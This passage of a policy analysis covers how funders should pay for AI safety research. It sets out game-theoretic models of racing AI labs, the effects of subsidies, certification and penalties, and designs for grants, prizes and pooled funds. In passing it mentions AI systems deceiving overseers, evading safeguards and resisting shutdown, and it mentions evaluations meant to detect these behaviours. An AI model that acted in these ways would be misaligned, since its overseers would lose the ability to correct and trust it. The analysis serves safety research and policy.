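This is the same trade as taking compute from capability research in Gan's model. Whether a year or two is enough depends on how fast safety knowledge grows. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, even with help from AI systems. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

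The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more cautious. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would move resources away from the riskiest research only after automated AI research passed a danger threshold, and they aren't sure that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its downsides. Labs could use the resources for safety or to spread the benefits of existing AI.

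Slowing AI development doesn't automatically give safety researchers more staff or compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to develop the next one. During that time the lab could keep all its staff and chips on capability research, using older models to help. Lifland estimates, though he is very uncertain, that such a rule would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He now favours limiting the compute that labs use for AI research and development. That would free chips for other uses, but only a minimum share or a contract would ensure that some went to safety.

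The details of a slowdown can matter more than its length. Lifland estimates that postponing a large training run by six weeks while continuing other research delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A funder who pays for such a delay therefore gains very little time, unless the lab also agrees to move the idle chips and the people who would have used them to safety research.

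## Allow for the response of rival labs

The models so far leave out the funded lab's competitors. In practice, a subsidy that changes one lab's behavior also affects how its rivals behave. A rival that fears falling behind may cut its safety work to catch up, and a disaster at that lab would harm everyone. A subsidy can therefore make the funded lab safer and still increase the total risk.

### A race between labs

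Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A lab that spends x units of compute on safety and y units on performance achieves

performance: p = B × y^β

safety: s = A × x^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 0, a powerful system is as easy to make safe as a weak one. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the lab uses more compute for safety.

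Safety, s, is measured as the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster. An s of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 10 percent chance that the lab causes a disaster.

Each lab's chance of winning the race is its share of the labs' total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every lab loses d. In the main version of the model any lab can cause a disaster, and in another version only the winner can. Each lab chooses the x and y that maximize its expected payoff, given what its rivals choose.

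Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameters. Their results are patterns that held for every combination they tried, not mathematical proofs.

### Cheaper compute for every lab

When the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. Cheaper compute leads labs to buy more for both purposes. If a lab doubles both x and y, its safety changes by a factor of

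2^(α − θβ)

With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is a θ of 1. Suppose a lab starts with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and doubles both kinds of compute. The chance falls to about 8.5 percent if θ is 0.5. It rises to about 11.7 percent if θ is 1.5, because the extra performance makes the system harder to secure and the extra safety compute doesn't fully offset this.

The effect of a general compute subsidy therefore depends on θ, which nobody has measured for dangerous systems. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. This is some evidence for a low θ, but the study concerns everyday behaviour. Preventing a highly capable agent from deceiving its overseers may get harder with scale, even if making a chatbot polite gets easier.

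An example with two identical labs, calculated from the model's equations, illustrates how labs respond to each other when θ is high. In this example, α and β are 0.5, θ is 1.5, A is 10, and B, d and the price of compute are all 1. Either lab can cause a disaster. Without a subsidy, the chance of a disaster is 10.9 percent. If a funder halves the price of compute for both labs, the chance rises to 11.6 percent. The labs nearly double their performance compute, but neither gains on the other, so both end up slightly worse off.

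### Leaders and laggards

A funder with only enough money for one lab has to consider how the subsidy changes the gap between the labs. Jensen and colleagues examined a race in which one lab gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, and the funder can halve the price of compute for either lab.

If any lab can cause a disaster and θ is low, it is better to subsidise the weaker lab. Both labs are then willing to spend on safety, but a larger gap would push the weaker one to spend less. With a higher θ, it is better to subsidise the stronger lab, because a comfortable lead lets it spend more on safety. Helping the weaker lab would narrow the gap and intensify the race. If θ is higher still, it is best to subsidise neither.

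If only the winning lab can cause a disaster, funding the stronger lab is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers most plausible cases. A funder's choice therefore depends partly on whether a lagging lab's system could also cause one. It probably could if the danger is misuse by criminals, since a model a few months behind the best may be capable enough.

A narrow lead can be especially dangerous. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same research, a lab that is only slightly behind may find it worthwhile to trade safety for performance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in people who played a simplified race. Unsafe development always earned players more in a given round, but it added to their risk of losing everything. By the experiment's formulas, two players who are always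 unsafe do worse than two who are always safe once that risk exceeds about 13 percent. People playing a game are only a rough guide to companies with boards and investors, but their behaviour supports the idea that those who are behind take more risks.

### Why helping the careful lab can backfire

Many funders prefer to fund the lab that worries most about safety. In the model, this can increase the risk, depending on what makes the lab careful.

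One lab may be more careful because it would lose more in a disaster (a higher d). In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried, it was better to subsidise its less careful rival. A subsidy to the careful lab pressures the rival into cutting safety. A subsidy to the rival reduces that pressure, and the careful lab doesn't sacrifice much safety to keep up. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a companion post, finds the same in examples with θ at 0.5 and 1.5. In one of its cases, this holds even though the careful lab is also better at producing safety.

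This isn't a general rule. When Jensen and colleagues made safety research ten times as productive and halved the productivity of performance research, subsidising the careful lab became the better choice at high values of θ.

A lab may also be careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the rival thinks safety is almost trivially easy. It is then better to subsidise the careful lab, since the rival would not use the subsidy to become safer. If the two labs disagree only moderately, the subsidy may do more good if it goes to the rival.

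The companion post suggests that the result for a higher d depends on how rivals behave when they fall behind. In this model they always keep competing, often by taking more risks. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a lab that knows it can't lead drops out, so a careful lab with a large advantage faces no reckless competitor. Large AI companies have customers to serve even when they are second or third, so it seems more realistic to assume that they keep competing.

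### A subsidy large enough to end the race

A sufficiently large subsidy to one lab can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, provided that a disaster would harm the labs. The funded lab gets so far ahead that more performance would hardly improve its chance of winning, so it spends its cheap compute on safety. Its rival has little chance of winning and buys much less performance.

The subsidy may have to be enormous to reduce the risk of a disaster. In the worked case, halving the price for one of the two labs raises that risk from 10.9 to 11.1 percent. A 99 percent discount lowers it to 8.3 percent but costs the funder about 4.3 times the value of the prize. Because smaller discounts can increase the risk, a funder can't assume that a modest grant will bring part of the benefit of a huge one.

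The result also requires the size of the prize to be fixed. If a lab profits from better performance even without a rival, it has a reason to keep improving its models after it has won. A government that picked a national champion would also create a very powerful company, a danger the model leaves out.

### Attach conditions to the money

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises the same researchers' comparison of three alternatives to a general compute subsidy: a discount only on compute used for safety, a discount on all compute for labs that an auditor certifies as safe enough, and a penalty for labs that fall short. All three promote safety better than a general subsidy, and the last two can be much more cost-effective than the first.

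*Safety and performance with competing managers* gives a simple example of the problem. Each of two labs can act safely or take a risk that triples its own payoff but has an even chance of leaving both with nothing. The table shows their expected payoffs, with the first lab's payoff first.

| | Second lab safe | Second lab risky |
|---|---|---|
| First lab safe | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| First lab risky | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

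Each lab does better by taking the risk, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.75 instead of 1. A penalty of more than 0.5 for taking the risk would reverse this, so both labs would act safely and neither would pay the penalty. A reward of more than 0.5 for acting safely would also work, but the funder would have to pay it to both labs.

A discount on safety compute is weaker because labs can use part of the benefit to move faster. The same post finds that when safety becomes cheaper to produce, labs also spend more on performance. Each unit of performance now adds less danger, so they can race harder. A certificate prevents this if it depends on the safety level the lab reaches, since a lab that adds performance must then do more safety work too.

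The next table adds these policies to the worked case. The certified level is a 3 percent chance that a lab causes a disaster. The last three columns are fractions of the prize. At a price of 1, the figures for performance compute also equal the quantity of compute.

| Policy for both labs | Chance of disaster | Performance compute per lab | Funder's cost per lab | Lab's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
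| None | 10.9% | 0.055 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 50% off all compute | 11.6% | 0.102 | 0.091 | 0.23 |
| 50% off safety compute | 9.3% | 0.065 | 0.033 | 0.26 |
| 30% off all compute if certified | 5.9% | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.32 |
| Penalty of 0.03 if not certified | 5.9% | 0.031 | 0 | 0.32 |

The certified discount costs only slightly more than the discount on safety compute, but reduces the chance of a disaster by more than three times as much. The penalty achieves the same safety and costs the funder only the audit. Both policies leave the labs better off than no policy would, because each lab benefits from its rival's restraint, so labs have a reason to support a rule that would punish them for breaking it.

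Certification also avoids the main problem with subsidising labs that have good reputations, which is that a careful lab might become less careful once it has the money, and a rival that the funder passes over might become reckless. With certification, every lab can qualify, and each must meet the standard after it receives the subsidy.

Only a government can impose a penalty, although any funder can offer a certified discount. ARI (2026) proposes that the US government set binding safety standards, penalise companies that miss them and supervise accredited verifiers. Companies would choose some of their verifiers, but the government would also assign audits. The German research institute ZEW proposes paying for milestones in safe generative AI, much as governments have promised to buy vaccines that don't exist yet. It argues that EU policy relies mostly on restrictions and penalties and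 offers few rewards for making AI safer.

### What a certifier has to observe

In the model, the auditor knows exactly how likely each lab is to cause a disaster. A real auditor would have to estimate this probability from at least four things: how much safety work the lab does, how productive that work is, how capable the lab's systems will be, and how much harder those systems become to make safe as they improve.

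The certifier has to see a lab's capability work, including unreleased models, as well as its safety budget. Suppose a lab in the worked case qualifies for the certified discount and keeps its promised safety spending, but secretly doubles its performance compute. Its chance of causing a disaster rises from 3 percent to 4.9 percent. The compute logs discussed earlier would help the certifier monitor capability work, but they can't show how dangerous a model is.

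The standard also has to cover the system the lab builds with the subsidy, not the one it had when it applied. One approach is to certify a spending plan, pay in stages and test the system before each payment. Since no test can directly measure a small chance of catastrophe, the certifier would have to combine several indirect measures, such as how often the system evades its safeguards. A lab that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them, so the certified level will be less reliable than it is in the model.

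A penalty requires the same information, but wrongly penalizing a lab does more harm than wrongly refusing it a discount, because the penalty could lead the lab to move its work somewhere with weaker rules.

### The number of labs and their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on market structure. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

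When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and catastrophe is more likely when it does. With enough firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, yet they keep racing. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains, a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, it can make catastrophe less likely because they also spend more on safety. Above the critical number, the effect reverses. In Jensen's model, the effect of cheaper compute depends on θ instead. In both models, a general subsidy is therefore unwise unless certain conditions are met, but the conditions differ. A funder would want both few competitors and a low θ before paying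 for a lab's compute without restrictions.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors consider several policies, including mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments to go slowly and a cautious public project. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. A public project that put safety before speed could also make private firms more careful. This seems to conflict with the finding that a subsidy to a careful lab can make its rival reckless. The likely explanation is that a public project can commit to staying slow, while a subsidised company can use its cheaper compute to compete.

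*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to the earlier model of a single lab's compute, and in this version more labs also mean more risk. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates but keeps the commercial benefit of arriving early. In the main scenario, two labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. Three labs put in 50 percent, and the chance is 75 percent. With either four or five labs, the share of compute is 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent.

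Those figures are based on the assumption that changing the number of labs without changing their speed leaves the danger the same. If each extra lab adds its own danger, the labs may do less capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still increases in the cases Gan calculated. Because Gan chose the strength of competition so that three labs would put 50 percent into capability research, the model isn't evidence that labs race this hard.

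### How much of a safety gain rivals give back

In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by racing harder. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept using 50 percent of their compute for capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs raise that share to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. A funder of safety research that every lab can use might therefore reduce its estimate of the benefit by about a third, though the right figure for real labs could be quite different.

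A minimum safety share has a similar weakness. If every lab must put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, the labs raise capability research to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent. It would fall to 4.1 percent if the labs also kept to the shared limit on capability research that is best for them as a group. Real labs would probably speed up less, because taking compute from customers would lose them revenue, which the model leaves out.

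This is another reason to certify that a lab's chance of disaster is low enough instead of certifying its safety spending, since a lab that spends enough on safety can still speed up. Gan similarly criticizes the White House accord for setting no limit on speed, so that a lab that passes the accord's audits still gains as much as before from beating its rivals.

### Whether rivals follow a lab that slows down

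A funder might pay one lab to slow its capability research and hope that others follow. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, others do follow if the lab can make a convincing commitment. Gan finds a more limited response, in which the other two labs reduce their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of compute if one of the three almost stops its own. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is only 27 percent of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

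When one lab holds back slightly, its rivals in Gan's model slow down if the prize for leading is large compared with what a lab earns without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With three labs, the threshold is a prize worth three times those other earnings. A funder who pays for restraint at one lab should therefore make some of the payment depend on similar commitments from the others.

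Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about restraint without a government rule. In their model, two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. Neither firm therefore faces any risk if both keep pace with it.

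Whether they do depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. Let u be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, l the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and z the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the rate of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the cutoffs are

(1 − z)(u − l) and (1 − z)u

Below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between the two cutoffs, they might race or keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above the higher cutoff, it makes sense for both firms to keep a safe pace rather than always race.

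For example, suppose u is 2 and l is 1. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If it advances at 90 percent of top speed, they are 0.1 and 0.2. At a disaster rate of 0.3, the firms can't avoid a race in the first case, but racing is not worthwhile in the second. Faster safety research therefore encourages restraint in this model, whereas it encourages speed in Gan's. The models differ because these firms can respond to each other over time and can avoid all risk by staying level with safety, while Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period and always face some danger.

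### Make progress visible

Restraint is easier to sustain when firms can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that keep new models secret for a while before release. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which makes cheating more attractive. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Evaluators who work inside labs and report on unreleased models could shorten it. Funding such evaluators might slow a race more than funding the same amount of safety research.

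More visibility doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can't restart once they stop, and each is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If news travels very slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But when news travels faster, a firm also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore destroy an early agreement to stop, which is restored only when monitoring improves further. A funder has less reason to worry about this when labs can slow down temporarily, because a lab that moves first can speed up again if nobody follows.

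Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research adds to a danger that all of them share, so the labs slow to the pace they would choose together. This weakens the earlier objection that publishing capability advances would help a lab's competitors. But a lab that publishes late or keeps some findings private has a reason to race again. Gan also doesn't address the possibility that foreign rivals could use the published findings.

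### Which conclusions hold across the models

The best-supported conclusion is that a funder should be wary of subsidising a lab's general compute. In Jensen's model, such a subsidy can raise the chance of disaster even when every lab receives it, and in Bueno de Mesquita's it always speeds up AGI. In both Jensen's and Gan's work, conditions that bind every lab also work better than restraint by one lab, because no lab then has to choose between safety and keeping up with its rivals.

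The claim that competition makes AI more dangerous has broad but not universal support. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can make firms deploy a risky technology too early to gain an advantage, especially if their systems are similar. It can also make them wait too long, because each would prefer to learn from another firm's experiments. In that case, a subsidy for early and careful testing could be useful even though it would speed up deployment.

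The advice on which lab to fund is much less reliable. It can reverse depending on θ, why a lab is careful, and whether a losing lab can cause a disaster. A funder can't observe θ and may not know why a lab's leaders care about safety. Unless it has good evidence on both, it should offer every lab the same certified terms instead of trying to pick the one whose rivals will respond well.

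## Choose the funding design

After deciding which research to fund, a funder still has to choose whom to pay and on what terms. It can fund researchers outside the labs, a lab's own team, or both. It can pay in advance, in proportion to what the lab spends, or only for results. These choices affect how much the lab itself pays for each additional dollar of safety research, and how much that research also advances capability.

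### Grants to researchers outside the labs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the new partners confirmed their support at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

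UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million for grants. Researchers can also get cloud computing, free use of commercial models, advice from AISI's alignment team and introductions to venture capital. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

In February AISI planned to open a second round in the summer. It has since closed applications and does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A programme that stops after one round gives students little reason to train for the field.

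The Alignment Project doesn't make safety research cheaper for a lab, and may even lead the lab to cut similar work of its own. How much its grants advance capability varies by project. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. They hope to make the result of training easier to predict and steer towards safer models. But they will also test whether a related change to the model speeds up training and improves performance, which would be a capability gain. Another grant pays economists at Yale and MIT to study rules and incentives for AI systems, which seems less likely to make models more capable.

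UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund makes additionality a condition. It has £5 million in total, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (*AISI Challenge Fund*). Applicants can easily claim to meet this condition, and AISI would have difficulty checking whether they do.

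The Alignment Project could provide some evidence if AISI asked the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down whether they did the research anyway. This would be less reliable than the lottery described earlier, because the winners had stronger proposals and might have found other money more easily. AISI's published figures cover applications and awards, not findings, and the projects are too recent for much else.

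### Large grants from foundations

Foundations now give far more than these government programmes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 11 funders and what they give to AI safety, including policy work and training as well as research. The table shows six of them.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
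| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

Expected giving for the whole list adds up to about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made its largest technical safety grant in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The recipient, Resolution, is a non-profit founded the month before to do alignment research. Under the terms in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving will pay $108 million in any case and another $52 million depending on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first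 conversation.

Holding back a third of the money protects the funder if Resolution can't find enough good researchers. But hiring is only an input to the research, and the condition is the same wherever the recruits come from. A recruit from a lab's safety team may add very little to safety research overall, so Coefficient Giving could have asked for a record of what each recruit did before.

Resolution plans no large training runs, which limits how much capability its own experiments can add. But part of an outside grant can still reach the labs, because outside researchers buy access to their models. For example, if an outside team spends 30 percent of a $100 million grant on access and half of that is profit for the lab, the lab receives $15 million that it can spend on anything.

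### Contracts with a lab's own safety team

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that the US government pay labs directly, through contracts with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI. CAISI could subsidise compute for alignment teams, pay labs to adopt control and verification technology, and support better monitoring of their models.

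The contracts would have to come out of a small budget. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work, including 184 staff. A leading lab can spend billions of dollars on compute in six months, so a subsidy that small could replace money the lab was already spending without anyone noticing.

A lab already buys compute for its alignment team, so subsidizing that compute mostly frees the lab's own money for other uses. A lab is less likely to have budgeted for verification devices that let outsiders check how it uses its chips, since these have little commercial value. CAISI would therefore add more safety by paying for the devices, which also don't make models more capable.

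### Payments to move work away from the riskiest research

IFP also adds detail to the plan that Fist and colleagues summarise, to move resources out of the riskiest automated research once it passes a danger threshold. The government would set the thresholds and give labs incentives to make the move. Labs could use the staff and compute to do safety research, help society withstand attacks, serve more customers or develop new applications.

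IFP doesn't recommend starting this now. It wants CAISI to write guidelines in advance, in case AI begins to improve extremely quickly. The guidelines would cover the right split between capability and safety research, and how to move researchers and chips without ruining the companies. Preparing early is sensible, because a government that started to define safety research during a crisis would probably do it badly.

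IFP doesn't specify the incentives, and their design could determine whether labs do more safety research. Suppose a lab has to move $100 million of compute out of dangerous research. It would earn $90 million by using the compute to serve customers and $30 million by using it for safety research. If the government pays $40 million for either use, the lab will serve customers. It will choose safety research only if the government pays over $60 million more for that than for serving customers. Equal payments would achieve the policy's main aim of taking resources away from dangerous research, but might add no safety research.

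Payments that begin at a threshold could also reward the labs that reach it. A lab that expected $200 million for stepping back from dangerous research would have a reason to start such research. One of IFP's own criteria is that a policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious labs. To meet that criterion, the government could offer the same payment to labs that stay below the threshold, or make labs that cross it pay for moving the work.

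### Matches and tax credits

A match reduces what a lab pays for each additional dollar of safety research, which a fixed grant doesn't do. Existing matches in AI safety mostly have a different purpose. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can pledge to match what a recipient raises elsewhere, for example at 2 to 1 up to a limit. At that rate, a non-profit would have to raise $100,000 from other donors to receive all of a $200,000 pledge.

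Such a match encourages other donors to give and tests whether they value the work. It doesn't affect a lab's budget. To do so, the funder would have to match the lab's own spending above an agreed baseline. Any capability spillover then depends on which projects the lab expands, and the lab will tend to expand those that also help its products. The funder can prevent this by matching only named kinds of work.

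A tax credit would provide matching funds for safety research through the tax authority. Companies would claim it on their tax returns, so the government wouldn't have to choose recipients, but it also couldn't easily judge individual projects. Tax inspectors would have to tell safety research from capability research. A lab that makes a loss would get nothing from an ordinary credit until it owed tax, unless the government paid the credit in cash. Large research companies seem to respond least to such credits, so a contract with each of the few leading labs looks like a better use of public money.

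### Donated compute and access to models

Labs often support outside researchers in kind. In August 2026 OpenAI announced $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models, shared among 14 projects chosen from more than 400 proposals. Each project therefore gets an average of about $71,000 in cash and at most the same in credits. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports that the projects last six months. Some concern AI safety, but others study jobs or government. Yonsei, for instance, will use AI to analyse how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government. A funder who counted the whole programme as safety spending would overstate how much goes to safety.

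Labs also fund individual researchers through fellowships. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) lists severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents among the fellowship's priorities. Anthropic's similar programme provides funding, mentoring and compute, and its fellows usually publish their research. Non-profits offer compute too. For example, the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines grants, compute and office space in San Francisco and Berlin.

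The cost to a lab of donating access to its models depends on whether it has spare chips. Overnight, when few customers are using the models, an extra experiment costs the lab little more than electricity. When demand exceeds the lab's computing power, which Anthropic says has usually been its situation, each credit displaces a paying customer. The face value of the credits is therefore a poor guide to what the lab gives up.

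Access of this kind is harder to divert to capability research than cash, because the lab's own researchers don't receive it. Its main limitation is that credits let outside researchers send requests to a model and read its answers, but not examine its parameters. A lab that dislikes their findings can also refuse to renew the credits. A funder could ask the lab to commit in writing to a fixed period of access, and not to withdraw it because of what the researchers publish.

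Some research needs hardware rather than access to a model. IFP wants companies to donate chips for testing ways to verify how a data centre uses its computing power. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack over $3 million, so few outside groups can buy their own.

### Prizes and advance purchases

A prize pays only for a result. The funder doesn't need to know the lab's baseline or costs, but it must be able to describe success in advance. Labs and other teams carry the risk of failure.

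Suppose a project would cost a team $3 million, bring it $1 million in other benefits and have a one-in-four chance of winning a prize. The team enters if the prize is above $8 million. If four such teams compete and one wins, the funder gets $12 million of research for slightly over $8 million, although some of the teams will have duplicated each other's work.

Prizes for alignment have been much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records a $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for a contest on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI system that doesn't resist being switched off. That amount might attract students and independent researchers, but it wouldn't change a leading lab's plans.

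IFP recommends prizes for verification technology, where the goal is easier to specify. One prize could go to whoever best works out what a data centre is doing from measurements such as its power use. IFP also proposes a larger contest in which each team receives a small cluster of chips and makes mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on this technology, so attracting newcomers could be as valuable as any winning entry.

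Prizes of this kind do little to advance capability, because a better way to monitor chips doesn't make a model smarter. A prize for the highest score on a safety test could advance it a lot if more capable models score higher. A prize also has no effect on a lab that is sure it will lose, or on one that has already solved the problem and only has to collect the money.

With an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that doesn't exist yet. IFP suggests one for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, as a defence against AI-assisted biological attacks. A government could make a similar promise for a verification device that passed specified tests. Such a contract would be much harder to write for alignment in general, since nobody can yet specify a test that an aligned system would pass and a deceptive one would fail.

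### Pooled industry funds

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Together with four philanthropic donors, they have financed a fund of more than $10 million for independent research since October 2023. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes two rounds of grants, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed the second group of recipients in December 2025. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

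The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The companies' own association now manages a fund that pays for independent evaluations of their models, which is a conflict of interest even if it has never affected a decision.

A pooled fund could solve part of the public-good problem. Suppose four labs agree that each will contribute a dollar only if the other three do. Each lab then gets four dollars of shared research for one dollar of its own, in effect a 75 percent discount.

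The companies don't seem to have pooled much money so far. The Forum's fund reports a total of at least $10 million, while OpenAI's single contribution to the Alignment Project was $7.5 million. Pooled money may also favour work that suits every member, such as shared tests, over research that could embarrass one of them.

### How much to spend in total

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk from AI. The estimate starts from the value that US agencies put on a life when they set safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease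 with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

In the model, society spends a share x of its income for a number of years, after which a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The chance that it kills everyone is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the chance without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and the period is ten years. Jones sets α so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

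| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The period lasts 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more current population | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of runs and averaged 8.1 percent. In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With risks of up to 10 percent, the best level was at least 1 percent of GDP in 87 percent of runs.

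One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) article on Jones's work. That is about 170 times what the 11 funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expect to give in 2026.

However, a simple check suggests the baseline result is too high. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The gap seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of income but spending as a share of a whole decade's income.

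With this simpler arithmetic and the other baseline values unchanged, spending the first dollar is worthwhile only if the risk without spending is above about 2.5 percent. Many experts think the risk is that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the arithmetic supports spending several percent of GDP a year. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP can therefore still be justified, but only with a higher risk than Jones's baseline, more effective research, or some weight on future generations and people in other countries.

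Even then, the estimate is for effective spending by anyone, not just labs. If labs cut their own spending on safety research by 90 cents for each dollar they receive, the funding is only a tenth as effective, and the optimal amount in Jones's model could be zero. The estimate supports looking for good ways to spend far more, but it doesn't justify giving a particular lab a larger grant.

### Should a tax on AI chips pay for it?

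Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and spend the revenue on safety research. He doesn't analyse the tax, but the two-output model suggests it could help in two ways. If faster capability progress harms outsiders, discouraging it does some good before the government spends any of the revenue, whereas most taxes discourage useful work. The tax also acts as a rough charge on capability, which makes it safer to subsidise research with a large spillover.

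However, a chip tax makes serving customers more expensive and, like the compute charge discussed earlier, falls on safety research unless the government exempts that work. Labs might also build data centres in countries without the tax.

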